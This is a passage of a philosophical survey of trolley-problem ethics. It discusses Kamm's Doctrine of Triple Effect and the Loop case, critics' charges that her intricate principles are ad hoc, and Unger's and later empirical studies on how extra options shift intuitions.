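Kamm anticipated the question of whether one trolley can pose two threats. In her Wagon Case, the diverted trolley stops on a button, which starts a wagon rolling round the loop towards the five, and the wagon stops when it hits the one man. The wagon looks like a new threat, and Kamm thinks Loop is morally the same, so she concludes that the returning trolley is a new threat too. Liao replies that if the two cases are alike, perhaps the wagon only continues the old threat.

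Alexander Pruss, who is sympathetic to the idea of triple effect, also doubts that it fits this case. In *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa* (Pruss 2022), he writes that there is nothing particularly bad about being hit from the front. He adds that the defeater in Kamm's story, the danger to the five from behind, doesn't exist, because the man is on the track. The host's mess, by contrast, is real until her guests clear it up. Pruss still allows that the bystander might not intend to hit the man.

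Kamm also suggests that the bystander might aim only to get the trolley away from where it was heading, and see the survival of the five as a fortunate side effect that makes up for the death of the one. She calls this interpretation unrealistic, but uses it to argue that a good can justify a harm even if the agent merely foresees the good.

Liao also asks why the distinction should matter morally, even if the bystander does have the right thoughts. He suspects that the host in the Party Case is exploiting her friends' sense of propriety, and that it would be more respectful to ask them for help. In his Dinner Case, you invite a rich friend to an expensive restaurant. You want his company, but you would not go if you had to pay, and you expect him to be so pleased that he will insist on paying. You don't invite him in order to get his money, but you still seem to be taking advantage of his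 wealth. In Dinner II, you have resolved to pick up the bill, drop no hints about its size and refuse his first offers, which corresponds to the refusal to give an extra push. Liao thinks that you are still treating your friend as a source of money, even though you are prepared to pay.

Kamm defends the Party Case by arguing that the guests only remove a mess they made, so they leave the host no better off than she would have been without them. Liao answers that friends do not just aim to break even. In any case, the defence doesn't apply to Loop, because the man on the track did nothing to bring the trolley round the bend. He leaves the five much better off than they would have been without him, and unlike the guests, he gets nothing in return.

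### Otsuka's cases

Otsuka accepts that a person can act because of a harm without intending it. His point about the Party Case is that nobody does something in order to mitigate the bad consequences of doing it. He denies that Loop has this structure. Turning the trolley lessens the threat to the five only because the trolley will stop when it hits the man. The rescue therefore depends on the collision, so the collision cannot be merely a remedy for a side effect of the rescue.

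Otsuka's Six Behind One Case shows what Loop would have to be like for the DTE to apply. A trolley is heading for five people and can be turned onto a side track that does not loop back. On this track is one man, and behind him are six others whom the trolley would kill if his body did not stop it. Turning the trolley saves the five whether or not it hits him. But you would not turn it if he weren't there, since you would then be killing six to save five. You therefore act because the trolley will hit him, and Otsuka agrees with Kamm that you need not intend to hit him. Someone might object that your aim is to minimise the number of deaths, and that hitting the man is a means to that. Otsuka replies that a nonconsequentialist's aim can simply be to save the five, provided that nothing about the way of saving them rules out doing so.

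One objection to the Extra Push argument gives the bystander a choice of tracks. Suppose there are two loops, one empty and one with a man on it. Using the empty loop would achieve nothing, so the bystander picks the other, apparently so that the trolley will hit the man. Picking that loop looks very much like giving an extra push. Otsuka at first relied on a Five Loop Case, in which he thought the bystander did intend to hit the man, and concluded that the bystander in Loop must intend it too. As Kamm relates, he later dropped the argument because he had come to think that the agent would also intend to hit the man in a comparable variant of Six Behind One, but not in the original. So we can't infer what an agent intends when he has only one track from what he intends when he can choose among several. Kamm denies that the bystander intends to hit the man even in the Five Loop Case.

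The Loop-Bridge Case tests whether Kamm can accept turning the trolley in Loop and still condemn pushing the man in Footbridge. Otsuka built it from a suggestion of Derek Parfit's and a case of Kamm's in which the side track is a circle that would bring the trolley back to where it started. In Otsuka's case, the one man is on a bridge. If you turn the trolley onto the circle, its movement makes him fall onto the track, where his body stops it. In Parfit's original version, the trolley runs over a lever that drops the man in front of it, and Parfit reported that Kamm thought it permissible to turn the trolley in that version.

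So it seems that one may not topple a man into the path of a trolley, but may send the trolley round a track where it will topple him into its own path. In both cases he falls from a bridge and his body saves the five. Otsuka uses John Martin Fischer's Ramp Case against the suggestion that the difference is that the agent moves the trolley and not the man. In that case, the agent sends the trolley up a ramp and it hits the man on his bridge. Otsuka agrees with Fischer that it can't matter morally whether a trolley goes to the right or upwards.

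Kamm answers that turning a trolley away from people has a point independent of hitting anyone, even if what happens next would defeat that point, whereas toppling a man has no such point. But in Loop-Bridge the trolley would only circle back to where it began. It is hard to believe that this brief detour makes the man's death permissible.

Otsuka concludes that it is wrong to turn the trolley in Loop, just as it is wrong to push the man in Footbridge. He very much doubts that anyone else will manage to distinguish the two cases, partly because he thinks any attempt can be refuted with material from Kamm's own writings.

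### Whether Loop ever refuted the DDE

If Otsuka is right that turning the trolley in Loop is wrong, Loop is not a counterexample to the DDE, which implies the same thing. But the extra bit of track then matters a great deal. *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem* (Kleingeld 2020) illustrates this by adding a drawbridge to the loop, between the one man and the five. When the bridge is up, the trolley cannot reach the five from behind, so the case is the same as the Bystander Case, and when it is down, the case is Loop. The bystander would therefore have to find out whether the bridge was up or down to know whether he may turn the trolley, even though the trolley will hit the man first and never reach the bridge. Thomson said that it would be "thoroughly odd" if permissibility depended on a connection of this kind.

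Kleingeld tries to avoid this consequence. She defends a principle against using a person merely as a means, which faces the same difficulty over Loop as the DDE. On her account, whether an agent uses someone depends on the agent's reasoning. She imagines two bystanders, Tili and Manuela. Tili turns the trolley to use the heavy man as a means of stopping it, and would push a man off a footbridge for the same reason. Manuela will save the greater number only if she can do so without using anyone who hasn't consented. She reasons that one person will die if she turns the trolley and five if she doesn't, so she turns it. She knows that the man's body will stop the trolley, but her reasoning does not treat this as a means of saving the five. Kleingeld compares her with a bystander who leaves the trolley alone. The bodies of the five then stop it from going round and killing the one, but nobody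 thinks that this bystander is using them.

An act that someone could perform for acceptable reasons does not become impermissible when someone else performs it for bad ones. So if Manuela may turn the trolley, Tili may too. Kleingeld argues that pushing the man in Footbridge is different because nobody could save the five that way without using him. Anyone would consider pushing him only because he is heavy enough to stop a trolley, and nobody would consider pushing a thin man standing next to him.

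This explains why people disagree so much about Loop, since they may be imagining different bystanders. But the man's weight matters to Manuela too. If he were thin, the trolley would kill him and go on to kill the five, and she would have no reason to turn it. She expects one death rather than five only because he would stop the trolley, even if she does not think of him that way. Can she leave this out of her reasoning and still understand what she is doing? Liao raised much the same question about Kamm's bystander.

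### Kamm's reservations

Kamm has reservations about the DTE. Otsuka notes that she raises several problems for it in *Intricate Ethics*, and one of her long-standing views limits how much any principle of this kind could explain. *Failures of Just War Theory* (Kamm 2004) argues that we cannot tell from an agent's state of mind whether an act is permissible. Suppose it is permissible to bomb a munitions plant although some children nearby will die, but the only available bombardier took the job because he wants to kill children. Kamm agrees with Thomson that the mission does not have to wait for a bombardier with better motives. *Terrorism and Several Moral Distinctions* (Kamm 2006) adds that a bad intention can make an act morally worse without making it impermissible.

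Suppose that two people turn the trolley in Loop, one because it will hit the man and the other in order to hit him. On the DTE, only the second has a forbidden intention. On Kamm's general view, though, turning the trolley is either permissible for both or impermissible for both. The DTE could then show at most that a person *could* turn the trolley without a forbidden intention, and something else would have to explain why turning it is permissible. In *Intricate Ethics*, Kamm therefore tries to restate the doctrine in terms of her causal principles, without mentioning states of mind. Otsuka finds it unclear how these principles would classify all of his looping cases.

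### Support from outside Loop

The DTE would be ad hoc if it served only to rescue the verdict on Loop. It would seem less so if people also needed its distinction between "because" and "in order that" in cases of another kind. Kamm gives a wartime example. Bombing a munitions plant will achieve nothing if the enemy can rebuild it, but the bombing will also harm and terrify people so badly that they don't. An agent who bombs the plant only because people will be harmed and terrified in this way need not intend that they are. In a version in *Failures of Just War Theory*, parents are too stricken by their children's deaths to rebuild. Kamm thinks deaths that sustain the plant's destruction differ morally from deaths needed to produce a further effect that ends the war. These cases have the structure she finds in Loop, but what one may do in them is no clearer than in Loop, so they give the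 DTE little support.

Pruss offers a better example in a post from 2020. Alice's leg is trapped under a tree, and she will lose it unless you move the tree now. Nearby, a grizzly bear that is hungry enough to eat only one person is about to eat Bob. If you move the tree, the bear will notice Carl and eat him instead. You can't otherwise help either man. Saving a stranger's leg doesn't by itself justify causing another stranger's death. But Carl's death will save Bob, so the number of deaths is the same whatever you do, and Pruss thinks that you may free Alice. You would not move the tree if Bob were going to be safe anyway, but you are not moving it in order to get Carl eaten.

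This example doesn't involve trolleys or loops, and together with Six Behind One it is good evidence that the distinction is real and sometimes matters. Pruss doesn't think we need a new doctrine to accommodate it. The traditional DDE already requires an act's good effects to be proportionate to its bad ones, and we need only let a good that results from an unintended harm count towards that proportion.

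He also requires that the intended good not be trivial compared with the harm. Otherwise one could excuse almost anything by finding some small benefit to aim at. Freeing Alice's leg meets this condition, and so does saving the five in Six Behind One. But if the bystander in Loop intends only to remove the threat from the front, all he intends for the five is the few extra moments before the trolley would come round again. In a 2011 post, Pruss had already objected that acting for so small a gain trivialises the death of the one. Kamm's own view that one more instant of life cannot justify a killing supports this objection. To intend a weighty enough good, the bystander has to intend that the five survive, and then it is very hard to deny that he intends the trolley to hit the man. The distinction between "because" and "in order that" therefore has independent support, but Kamm can apply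 it to Loop only by separating the front threat from the rear one, and that separation has almost no support apart from the verdict on Loop itself.

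## The objection that intricate principles only redescribe intuitions

Some critics think much of Kamm's theory is no better supported than her distinction between the front threat and the rear one. Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, compares her to the astronomers who followed Ptolemy. In Ptolemy's system, the planets moved on small circles, called epicycles, which themselves moved around the earth on larger circles. In the popular version of the story, astronomers added another epicycle whenever observations disagreed with the system. Norcross thinks Kamm keeps adding distinctions in the same way, and that many of them look ad hoc.

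If a philosopher may add a distinction whenever a verdict doesn't fit her principle, she can make the principle match any set of verdicts, including mistaken ones. The principle would then only restate the verdicts in more abstract words. Brand-Ballard remarks that Kamm hasn't yet found an intuition of her own that she can't formulate a principle for. He also wonders why someone so sure of her verdicts on difficult cases needs principles.

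Critics complain that Kamm's principles are too complicated, that she repairs them after each counterexample, that few people share the verdicts she relies on, and that she divides up events and threats in doubtful ways. One can accept some of these complaints and reject others. For example, a long principle may have a good reason for every clause, and even a short principle may include an exception added to save it from a counterexample.

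### What makes a clause ad hoc

A clause added to save a principle from a counterexample is ad hoc only if there is no independent reason for it. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted, and the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier saved the theory by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Astronomers then found Neptune where his hypothesis implied it would be. He later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by supposing another unknown planet, but nobody ever found it.

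Moral philosophers can't test a new clause with a telescope, but it can still have independent support. It may imply plausible verdicts on cases that its author had not considered, or it may follow from an idea that people accept for other reasons. The DTE has some support of the first kind, since its distinction between "because" and "in order that" also seems to matter when you free Alice's leg from the tree. This kind of support is weaker than Le Verrier's, because the philosopher who invents a new case usually judges it too, and she already knows which verdict would support her principle.

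### Counting the rules that fit

Fit alone is weak evidence for a principle, because many incompatible rules can fit the same verdicts. Suppose that only five features of a case could matter, such as whether the agent touches the victim or whether the death helps to save the five. Each feature is either present or absent, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible cases. A rule labels each case permissible or impermissible, which gives 2^32 possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. If the verdicts on twelve cases are fixed, a rule that fits them can still label the other twenty in any way, so 2^20 = 1,048,576 rules fit perfectly. In each of those twenty cases, half of these rules permit the act and half forbid it. Knowing only that a rule fits the twelve verdicts therefore gives no indication of whether it is right about a thirteenth.

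Each new verdict halves the number of rules that fit, but adding a feature increases it enormously. Suppose a thirteenth verdict refutes a philosopher's favourite rule, and she responds by adding a sixth feature. There are now 64 possible cases. The thirteen verdicts leave 51 of them open, so more than two quadrillion rules fit.

Nobody would propose most of these rules, so something besides fit must already be ruling them out. That may be simplicity. Some rule among the 4.3 billion will always fit the twelve verdicts, but only 112 of them depend on two features or fewer. If the verdicts were decided by coin toss, the chance that any of the 112 would fit them all would be less than 3 per cent, so it would be impressive if a rule that simple did fit.

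A moral idea can also reduce the number of candidate rules by specifying whether each feature counts for or against an act. If every feature can only make an act harder to justify, just 7,581 of the 4.3 billion rules remain before we consider any verdicts. Under this restriction, a feature can still matter in one context and not in another, as Kamm thinks some do. Norcross replies that anyone who claims this must explain the difference.

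New cases can also test whether a rule does more than redescribe intuitions, provided that the philosopher fixes the rule before considering them. Someone who guessed the verdicts on ten new cases by tossing a coin would match all ten only once in 1,024 tries on average.

Lawlor (2009), in a sympathetic review of *Intricate Ethics*, says that Kamm is best read as arguing to the best explanation, so that her case for her own view depends on her arguments against the alternatives as well as on her intuitions. This describes her method fairly, and eliminating a rival is progress. But she can only eliminate rivals somebody has thought of, and the count suggests there are very many others. Kamm herself denies that fit with intuitions is sufficient, so the question is whether her distinctions have anything else in their favour.

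### The sped-up trolley and the severed head

Norcross asks why Kamm describes the five's original problem in Loop as a trolley coming from the front, rather than a trolley coming at a certain speed. In his example, a very large person is walking towards a line with no side tracks. He will have crossed it before the trolley arrives, unless we speed the trolley up so that it hits him and stops. If speed distinguishes threats, speeding up the trolley rids the five of their original problem and creates a new one, which the collision then removes, as in Loop. Norcross doesn't know what Kamm would say about this case, but he suspects that most nonconsequentialists would object to speeding up the trolley.

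Kamm answers that speeding up the trolley helps save the five only by making it hit the man. She then changes the case so that speeding it up also helps in another way. In her version, the trolley will jump over the five only if it goes faster. It will then hit a man on the other side, which keeps it from looping back and killing the five anyway.

This reply is not ad hoc. Kamm uses the same test to distinguish turning a trolley from toppling a man. It also gives her a reason to treat direction and speed differently, because a faster trolley is still heading for the five, while a turned trolley is not. In Loop, though, the track brings the turned trolley back toward the five. The test helps Kamm only if it matters that the trolley was briefly heading elsewhere, and Norcross doesn't think it does, since he would describe the five's problem as a trolley that was going to hit and kill them.

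Norcross next attacks Kamm's verdict that one may not turn the trolley in the Tractor Case, where the trolley would push the one man into the tractor's path. He first modifies the Bystander Case so that the trolley cuts off the one man's head when it hits him, and the head rolls down a gentle slope. This would not change anyone's verdict. He then imagines that the man's head is unusually large and will roll into the path of a tractor and stop it. He calls this case "Heeeed", after a line in a film.

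Norcross argues that Heeeed is morally the same as the Tractor Case, because it can't matter whether the trolley pushes the whole man in front of the tractor or only his head. He also thinks Heeeed is morally the same as the Bystander Case with the severed head, because otherwise it would be permissible to decapitate a man only if his head did no good. If both comparisons hold, the Tractor Case and the Bystander Case must get the same verdict, and Kamm is wrong to judge them differently.

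The comparison with the Bystander Case is the weak one. Norcross finds it absurd that turning the trolley should suddenly become impermissible because a tractor has come into view. But if nothing could stop the tractor, everyone would agree that turning the trolley had become impermissible, since the five would die anyway and the one would die for nothing. The tractor therefore removes the bystander's original justification, and the dispute is over whether using the man's head to stop the tractor can replace it. Kamm can deny that it can without believing that decapitation is worse when it is useful.

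He does raise a difficulty for how she describes such cases. Replying to Henry Richardson, another of her commentators, Kamm discusses a case in which a trolley and an organ disease both threaten the five. She says that their rescue from the trolley is already a component of the greater good, although they have not yet been cured. By 2013, she had concluded from Tractor Case II that escaping one of two threats need not be any part of the greater good. So between 2008 and 2013 she changed her account of what the good consists of because of a verdict on a case, which is the pattern Norcross complains of.

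### Doubts about the flip side

Norcross worries more generally that Kamm's theory has what he calls shaky metaphysical foundations. On some widely held accounts of causation, turning the trolley simply causes the five to be saved. Kamm needs the trolley's moving away and the five's being safe to be one event, but philosophers don't agree on how to count events. Norcross also points out that the two seem to be the same only because we assume, for example, that the track does not lead back and that trolleys do not jump.

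He then supplies similar guarantees in Transplant, where a machine performs the operations and nobody can stop it once the surgeon has pressed the start button. Why not say that removing the young man's organs *constitutes* the five patients' being free of the threat of organ failure? Kamm has a good answer. A guarantee that one event will follow another does not make them the same event. The machine still has to put the organs into the patients, and until it does they are dying. In the Bystander Case, nothing remains to be done once the trolley has turned.

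Norcross also describes Kamm as caring about the exact details of causal processes, down to the number of links in a chain. Kamm says that this misses her emphasis on what an act requires. She thinks it is important whether an act needs a harm to achieve its good or merely happens to involve one, but the number of links does not matter to her in itself.

### The tree trolley

Norcross's strongest example is one of Kamm's own cases. Suppose a trolley is heading for five people and we can turn it onto a track with three people or onto a track with one. Everyone, including Kamm, agrees that we may turn it towards the one. In her "tree trolley" case, we can at first turn the trolley only towards the three. Once it is on its way to them, we reach a second set of points, where we can turn it again, towards the one. Kamm thinks we may not turn it the second time. Everyone Norcross has asked, including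 committed nonconsequentialists, finds it obvious that we may.

Kamm's explanation, as Norcross reports it, is that the one person was not originally "physically susceptible to harm", because a single redirection could not have sent the trolley into him. He became susceptible only when we turned the trolley towards the three. Kamm thinks it is wrong to harm him by several redirections, though she does not claim that harming such a person this way is always wrong.

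Norcross asks what counts as a single redirection. It can't be a single decision, since one could decide at the start to pull both levers. If it is a single physical action, then tying the levers together, or installing a button that switches both sets of points, would turn two redirections into one. The moral difference would then depend on how the controls were connected. Kamm might say that pulling the tied levers still causes two redirections, because two sets of points move. But then she would have to explain why the number of sets that move affects what we may do to the person at the end of the line.

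This clause looks ad hoc in the full sense. The PPH as Kamm stated it in her 2013 lectures seems to permit the second turn, because the safety of the three is the flip side of the trolley's moving away from them. To forbid that turn she needs an additional condition, which yields a verdict that hardly anyone else shares. Kamm does connect the condition with a moral idea, that we may substitute the three for the five but the second turn would subordinate the one to the three. Norcross can't see why that follows, and tying the levers together makes it no easier to see.

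### Verdicts that few people share

The tree trolley is one of several such cases. Norcross says that for many of Kamm's verdicts, including some crucial to her argument, he has found nobody who agrees. Most of the people he asked had no background in consequentialism. Brand-Ballard lists several verdicts that Kamm expects readers to treat as fixed points. In one pair of cases, a pilot in a just war may bomb a munitions factory if the vibrations will collapse a school's roof and kill the children inside, but not if pieces of the bomb will fly into the school and kill them.

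Brand-Ballard also thinks that Kamm is less generous to her opponents than she needs her readers to be. Kamm criticises Peter Unger partly because she doesn't share the intuitions he relies on, but a reader who treated her book the same way would not get far with it. She also disagrees with nonconsequentialists, including Elizabeth Anscombe, Thomas Nagel and Warren Quinn. Woollard asks what readers should do when they no longer have intuitions about the cases. They can stop following the argument or defer to someone with a more refined moral palate, but it is hard to see why they should trust judgments they cannot check.

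L. W. Sumner had made a similar complaint about Thomson. He said that when he did not share one of her intuitions, the rest of the argument became merely "an interesting exercise". Lawlor replies that Kamm is often at her best when she accepts her opponents' intuitions for the sake of argument and shows that their conclusions do not follow. He adds that some of her examples may change what readers find intuitive. In one, the wind blows away twenty people's five-dollar bills, and the only way to recover the money is to take and invest the one remaining bill, whose owner will get nothing back. Kamm points out that if we may take it, everyone, including the twenty, has a weaker claim to his own five dollars.

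Lawlor also endorses Kamm's reply to Peter Singer that consequentialists rely on intuition too, since they find it plausible that one should maximise the good. The reply is correct, so consequentialists cannot dismiss intuitions altogether. But it does not support the verdicts that other nonconsequentialists reject. A principle that draws on dozens of fine-grained verdicts can go wrong at any of them, and if only Kamm holds a verdict, a clause that fits it may reflect nothing more than her own intuitions.

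### Would a simpler rule do better?

Some people who find Kamm's theory too intricate still want to keep nonconsequentialism. According to Norcross, Richardson thinks Kamm goes wrong at the beginning, when she agrees with Thomson about Loop. If she gave up that verdict, she could make do with a simple ban, perhaps with exceptions, on harming some people as a means of benefiting others.

Richardson (2008), in *Discerning Subordination and Inviolability*, also replaces the loop, using a side track that leaves the main line and later rejoins it (his Bypass Case). If the side track rejoins the main line before reaching the five, the trolley will come at them from the front whether or not anyone turns it. Kamm then has no rear threat to contrast with the front one, though the case otherwise looks just like Loop.

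Norcross also objects to the simple ban. In his example, a meteor will kill a great many people unless somebody launches a missile at noon. An accident in the launch room has killed one scientist, whose body is slumped in front of the button, and knocked another unconscious. A general outside can throw in a grenade. The blast will push the body onto the button and launch the missile, but it will also kill the unconscious man. His death is only a side effect, so the ban allows it. Afterwards the general learns that the launcher had a safety device that would have blocked the launch if it had detected any sign of human life. The man's death was therefore a means to the launch, so under the ban the general seems to have acted wrongly.

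Richardson partly answers this by suggesting that when we say someone harms a person "as a causal means", we imply that the agent *sees* the harm as necessary. The general did not know about the safety device, so he did not harm the man as a means in this sense. But if he had known about it, the ban would have forbidden him to throw the grenade, even though the same people would have lived and died. Someone who thinks the device makes no moral difference must therefore reject both the simple ban and Kamm's complex one.

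The ban also does not cover the Gas Case or the driver's bomb, since neither death is a means to anything. Kamm thinks discussions of the problem mistakenly concentrate on Footbridge and neglect the bomb. Richardson's rule is simpler partly because it explains less. If he wants to condemn the doctors in the Gas Case, he will need a second rule.

### Is complexity a fault?

Kamm distrusts simple principles because, as she told Voorhoeve, there are so many delicate distinctions to draw. Other systems of rules are complicated too. A tax code can run to thousands of pages, and native English speakers follow grammatical rules that linguists find very hard to state. Nobody rejects a description of English because it is long. Copernicus used epicycles, and he was still right that the planets go round the sun.

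The comparisons with law and grammar show that a complex principle can be correct, but legal and grammatical rules get their authority differently from moral ones. A clause in a tax code is valid because a legislature passed it, even if it is a clumsy exception that nobody can justify. A rule of English is correct if it accurately describes what speakers accept. If moral principles were like rules of grammar, describing people's intuitions would be Kamm's whole task, and her critics could hardly object that she does only that. But Kamm thinks everyone could be mistaken about a moral question, so she needs more from a principle than an accurate description of what people accept.

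A passage in *The Cambridge companion to Kant and modern philosophy* (2006) complains, on grounds unrelated to consequentialism, that analytic philosophers write principles full of "epicyclic subclauses" to deal with counterexamples, and that the results tend to hide the values on which we should be deciding. Richardson similarly finds Kamm's main ideas "Kammouflaged", and his own summary of her Doctrine of Productive Purity supports this. He takes it to say that one may justify a harm because it is needed to *sustain* the greater good. Kamm replies that he misunderstands her, since the harm must also result from that good working itself out. If a specialist writing about the book can drop a condition this important, it is doubtful that ordinary agents could use the principle to guide their actions.

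The principle could still be true, and complexity is not a fault in itself. But the count suggests a better way to put the objection. A philosopher who allows herself more features and exceptions can choose among far more rules, so she needs more evidence that she has chosen the right one. Kamm can support the basic contrast between the Bystander Case and the Gas Case with widely shared verdicts and a distinction that also covers Lazy Susan, but she has very little evidence for the clause about a single redirection.

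### What trolley cases leave out

Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, thinks that fitting principles to trolley cases is a distraction. Fried (2012), in *What does matter?*, notes that in nearly all these cases an individual makes a one-off decision knowing exactly what each choice will bring about, and the potential victims are particular people nearby. She argues that outside criminal law, almost all the harm that people do to others comes from useful activities that put unidentified people at some risk. She thinks that principles fitted to trolley cases cannot be used to determine which of these risks are permissible.

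Fried's example in Stanford Law School's *On Trolley Cars, Blame, and Other Diversions* is driving. A careful driver at 55 miles an hour may still hit a cyclist. The risk would be lower at 45 and lower still at 10, but never zero. Legal philosophers usually say one may drive as long as one is not negligent. When Fried asks what that means, they say it means reducing the danger to others as far as one can without taking on an intolerable burden. She regards this as the utilitarian weighing of costs and benefits under another name.

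The count helps to explain her objection. Suppose the sixth feature is whether the death is certain or only possible. Even if we knew the right verdict on all 32 cases in which the death is certain, the other 32 would remain open, and 4.3 billion rules would still fit the known verdicts. More trolley cases will not reduce that number, however carefully Kamm chooses them, because the deaths in them are certain.

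In *Facing Up to Scarcity*, a review of Fried's later book, Vallentyne agrees that artificially simple cases would give little or no support to a principle on their own. But he says that almost no moral philosopher relies on them alone. He adds that verdicts about real cases can also be manipulated and may not generalise, and that simple cases at least let philosophers study one factor at a time. He recommends keeping the simple cases and adding more kinds of cases and more rival principles.

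Some philosophers have begun to do this. Lillehammer describes an essay in which Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless treat putting someone at risk as a kind of harm. They hold that innocent people have a right against it, which other considerations can override, and they extend a version of the DDE to cover probabilities. So Fried is too pessimistic if she thinks that nobody can state such principles for risky acts. But every driver would infringe this right, and Nelkin and Rickless would have to explain what overrides it when someone drives at 55 miles an hour, without appealing to costs and benefits.

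## Unger's case that the intuitions respond to irrelevant features

Kamm thinks the right principle is complicated because there are many delicate moral distinctions to draw. In *Living High and Letting Die*, Unger (1996) argued instead that our basic moral values are fairly simple, but that our verdicts on these cases also respond to features that don't matter morally, such as whether a dangerous object is already moving. If so, a principle that fits all the verdicts will reflect our biases as well as our values.

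Unger calls the usual approach preservationism. Preservationists treat all or nearly all of our verdicts as accurate signs of our values, and require any principle to accommodate them. Because the verdicts are so varied, the principle has to be extremely complex, while the psychology behind the verdicts can be simple. Unger lists Kamm, Thomson and Warren Quinn among the philosophers who come close to this view. On his own opposing view, liberationism, many verdicts come from sources far removed from our values and often conflict with those values. He still trusts some verdicts, which he thinks reflect our values well and can free us from the influence of the others.

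Most of Unger's book is about aid to the poor. People condemn a driver who lets a wounded man lose his leg rather than get blood on the seats of a vintage sedan, but not someone who throws away an appeal from UNICEF when a $100 cheque would have saved more than thirty children. Unger attributes the second reaction largely to a feeling that it's futile to save a few people when so many others will die anyway. In his fourth chapter, he applies the same approach to trolley cases.

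### Four options and two

In Unger's main case, an empty trolley is rolling towards six people who are trapped on the track. The agent has four options:

- He can do nothing, and the six will die.
- He can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto another line, where it will kill three people.
- He can divert a light trolley into its path. The collision will derail both trolleys and kill the light one's two heavy passengers.
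- He can start up, by remote control, the roller skates of a very heavy man on a nearby path. The man will roll in front of the trolley and stop it, and he will die.

The agent sends in the skater. Unger reports that most people think he acted well.

He then removes the two middle options, so that the agent can only do nothing or send in the skater. This is close to the Footbridge Case, and most people say sending in the skater is terribly wrong. Yet when people consider both versions side by side, they all say the agent's conduct is morally the same in each, so these three judgments can't all be correct.

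Unger also removed the middle options one at a time, and reports the following verdicts.

| Options besides doing nothing | What the agent does | Most people's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Skater | Sends in the skater | Wrong |
| Switch, skater | Sends in the skater | Wrong |
| Switch, light trolley, skater | Sends in the skater | Good |
| Light trolley | Diverts the light trolley | Wrong |
| Switch, light trolley | Diverts the light trolley | Good |

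This is a problem for anyone who wants a principle to fit the verdicts. Kamm's PPH, for example, concerns how the skater's death relates to the survival of the six. His death is a mere means of saving them whatever else the agent could have done, so the PPH counts against using him in each of the first three rows, which conflicts with the verdict in the third. A rule that always minimises deaths fits the third row but not the first two.

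A rule could fit every verdict by making permissibility depend on which other options are available. But the people who gave the verdicts also say that the extra options make no moral difference, so the rule would contradict that judgment. The philosopher has to give up one of the judgments, and she can't decide which by fit alone.

Unger thinks this nearly refutes preservationism. A preservationist could reply that she only promised to keep *nearly* all the verdicts, and Kamm has changed some of hers. Unger answers that there are infinitely many such pairs of cases, of very different kinds. The strength of that answer depends on how good the evidence is that people's verdicts change in this way.

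### Does the verdict really change?

Unger reports what "most" people say but gives no percentages. Norcross tried the cases on several of his classes. In each, he sent a random half of the students out and described the four-option case to the rest. Between 75 and 85 per cent of them said that the agent may send in the skater, and the others said that he must do nothing. Norcross then brought back the other half and gave them the two-option version. In all but one class, between 65 and 75 per cent of this half said that the agent must do nothing. In the remaining class, a slight majority said that he may send in the skater. Norcross asked both halves whether the middle options made a moral difference, and every student said no.

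None of these students had to contradict themselves, since someone who thinks the middle options irrelevant can approve of sending in the skater in both versions. But students were assigned a version at random, and in most classes approval differed between the two halves by roughly 40 to 60 percentage points. So for about half the students, the verdict seems to have depended on which version they heard. Norcross agrees with Unger that one may send in the skater, and uses the result only to show the "epistemic fragility" of such intuitions.

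In *To push or not to push*, Weijers (2015) surveyed 468 undergraduates in New Zealand about a pedestrian who pushes a very large man off a footbridge to save five people. He varied at random whether the pedestrian had two, three or five options. With two options, 41.8 per cent said that pushing the man was permissible. With five, a majority said so, and this majority was larger than the one that had condemned pushing with two.

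One of the five options was to push a large man who was holding another, which would kill both. A commenter on Weijers's post suggested that this option could act as a decoy. Shops sometimes stock an obviously bad bargain to make a similar product look good, and pushing one man may look better next to pushing two. Weijers accepted that this might explain any difference between the versions with three and five options. But approval was significantly higher with three options than with two, and the only option added there was a switch that would kill three men, so a decoy can't be the whole explanation.

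The results fit Unger's account less well when participants read his own wording. Wiegmann and Meyer (2015), in *When killing the heavy man seems right*, gave Unger's cases to people online and asked which option the agent should choose. With only two options, 83 per cent chose to send in the skater. So the negative verdict that Unger reports didn't appear, and adding options could do little to raise the figure. Wiegmann and Meyer suspect that his wording draws attention to the number of deaths.

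Wiegmann and Meyer then wrote new cases in which a train threatens nine workers and a railway employee has either two options or six. With two options, 56 per cent chose to push a heavy man off a bridge and 44 per cent chose to do nothing. With six, 52 per cent chose to push him and 17 per cent chose to do nothing. They count this as support for Unger, because pushing became significantly more popular *relative to doing nothing*. But the proportion of people who chose to push didn't rise. Perhaps those unwilling to push chose another way of intervening when they had one.

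In a further experiment, support for pushing did rise, from 29 per cent to 71 per cent, but the researchers asked one group whether the employee should do the only thing that would save the nine, and asked the other to choose among six options. Weijers's survey is better evidence because he asked everyone the same question about permissibility. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, a later study of moral philosophers and lay people, also found that extra options raised people's ratings of pushing. So the effect is probably real, but its size varies widely with the wording, and Unger was too confident about what most people think of the two-option case.

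### Separating, grouping and protophysics

Unger's main explanation is a habit he calls projective separating. We tend to see some people in a case as sharing a situation and its problem, and everyone else as outside it. We then think it wrong to solve that problem by harming an outsider, even if he would lose far less than the people who share it. In the opposite habit, projective grouping, we see people as sharing the same situation, so we regard any of them as "fair enough game" for a solution.

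Unger thinks the middle options in the four-option case lead us to extend the group step by step. The three people on the side track are across a switch from the six, so we group them together. The two passengers are on the same network of tracks, which makes eleven. The skater is heavy, like the passengers, and is on wheels and under remote control, so he becomes the twelfth. Without the middle options, we see him as a man on a nearby path who is not involved in the accident.

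Unger supports this with two more cases. In the Yard Case, the agent can save six people from a trolley by sending a second trolley into it. Both trolleys will run down a hill and across a road, and kill a man asleep in a hammock in his own yard. Most people say this is wrong. In the Small Missile Case, the agent can reroute a missile from six people to a man asleep in his yard, and most people approve. Unger concludes that the man's being on his own property doesn't explain the objection in the Yard Case. In his view, we see the trolley as a problem only for the people on the track, but we don't associate the missile with anyone in particular.

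However, these verdicts don't favour Unger over Kamm. In the Yard Case, much as in her Two-Trolleys Case, the agent brings in a second trolley as a means of stopping the first. In the Small Missile Case, he redirects the thing that threatens the six. The PPH therefore implies both verdicts without reference to grouping. A better test would keep the man in his hammock and have the agent turn the *original* trolley into the yard.

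Unger's second mechanism is "protophysics", a set of crude ideas about motion that we mistake for moral ones. When someone will be seriously harmed, we find it harder to justify moving a person into an object than moving the object into the person. We also find it harder to justify changing an object's speed than its direction, speeding it up than slowing it down, setting it in motion than accelerating it when it is already moving, and applying force to it than letting gravity move it.

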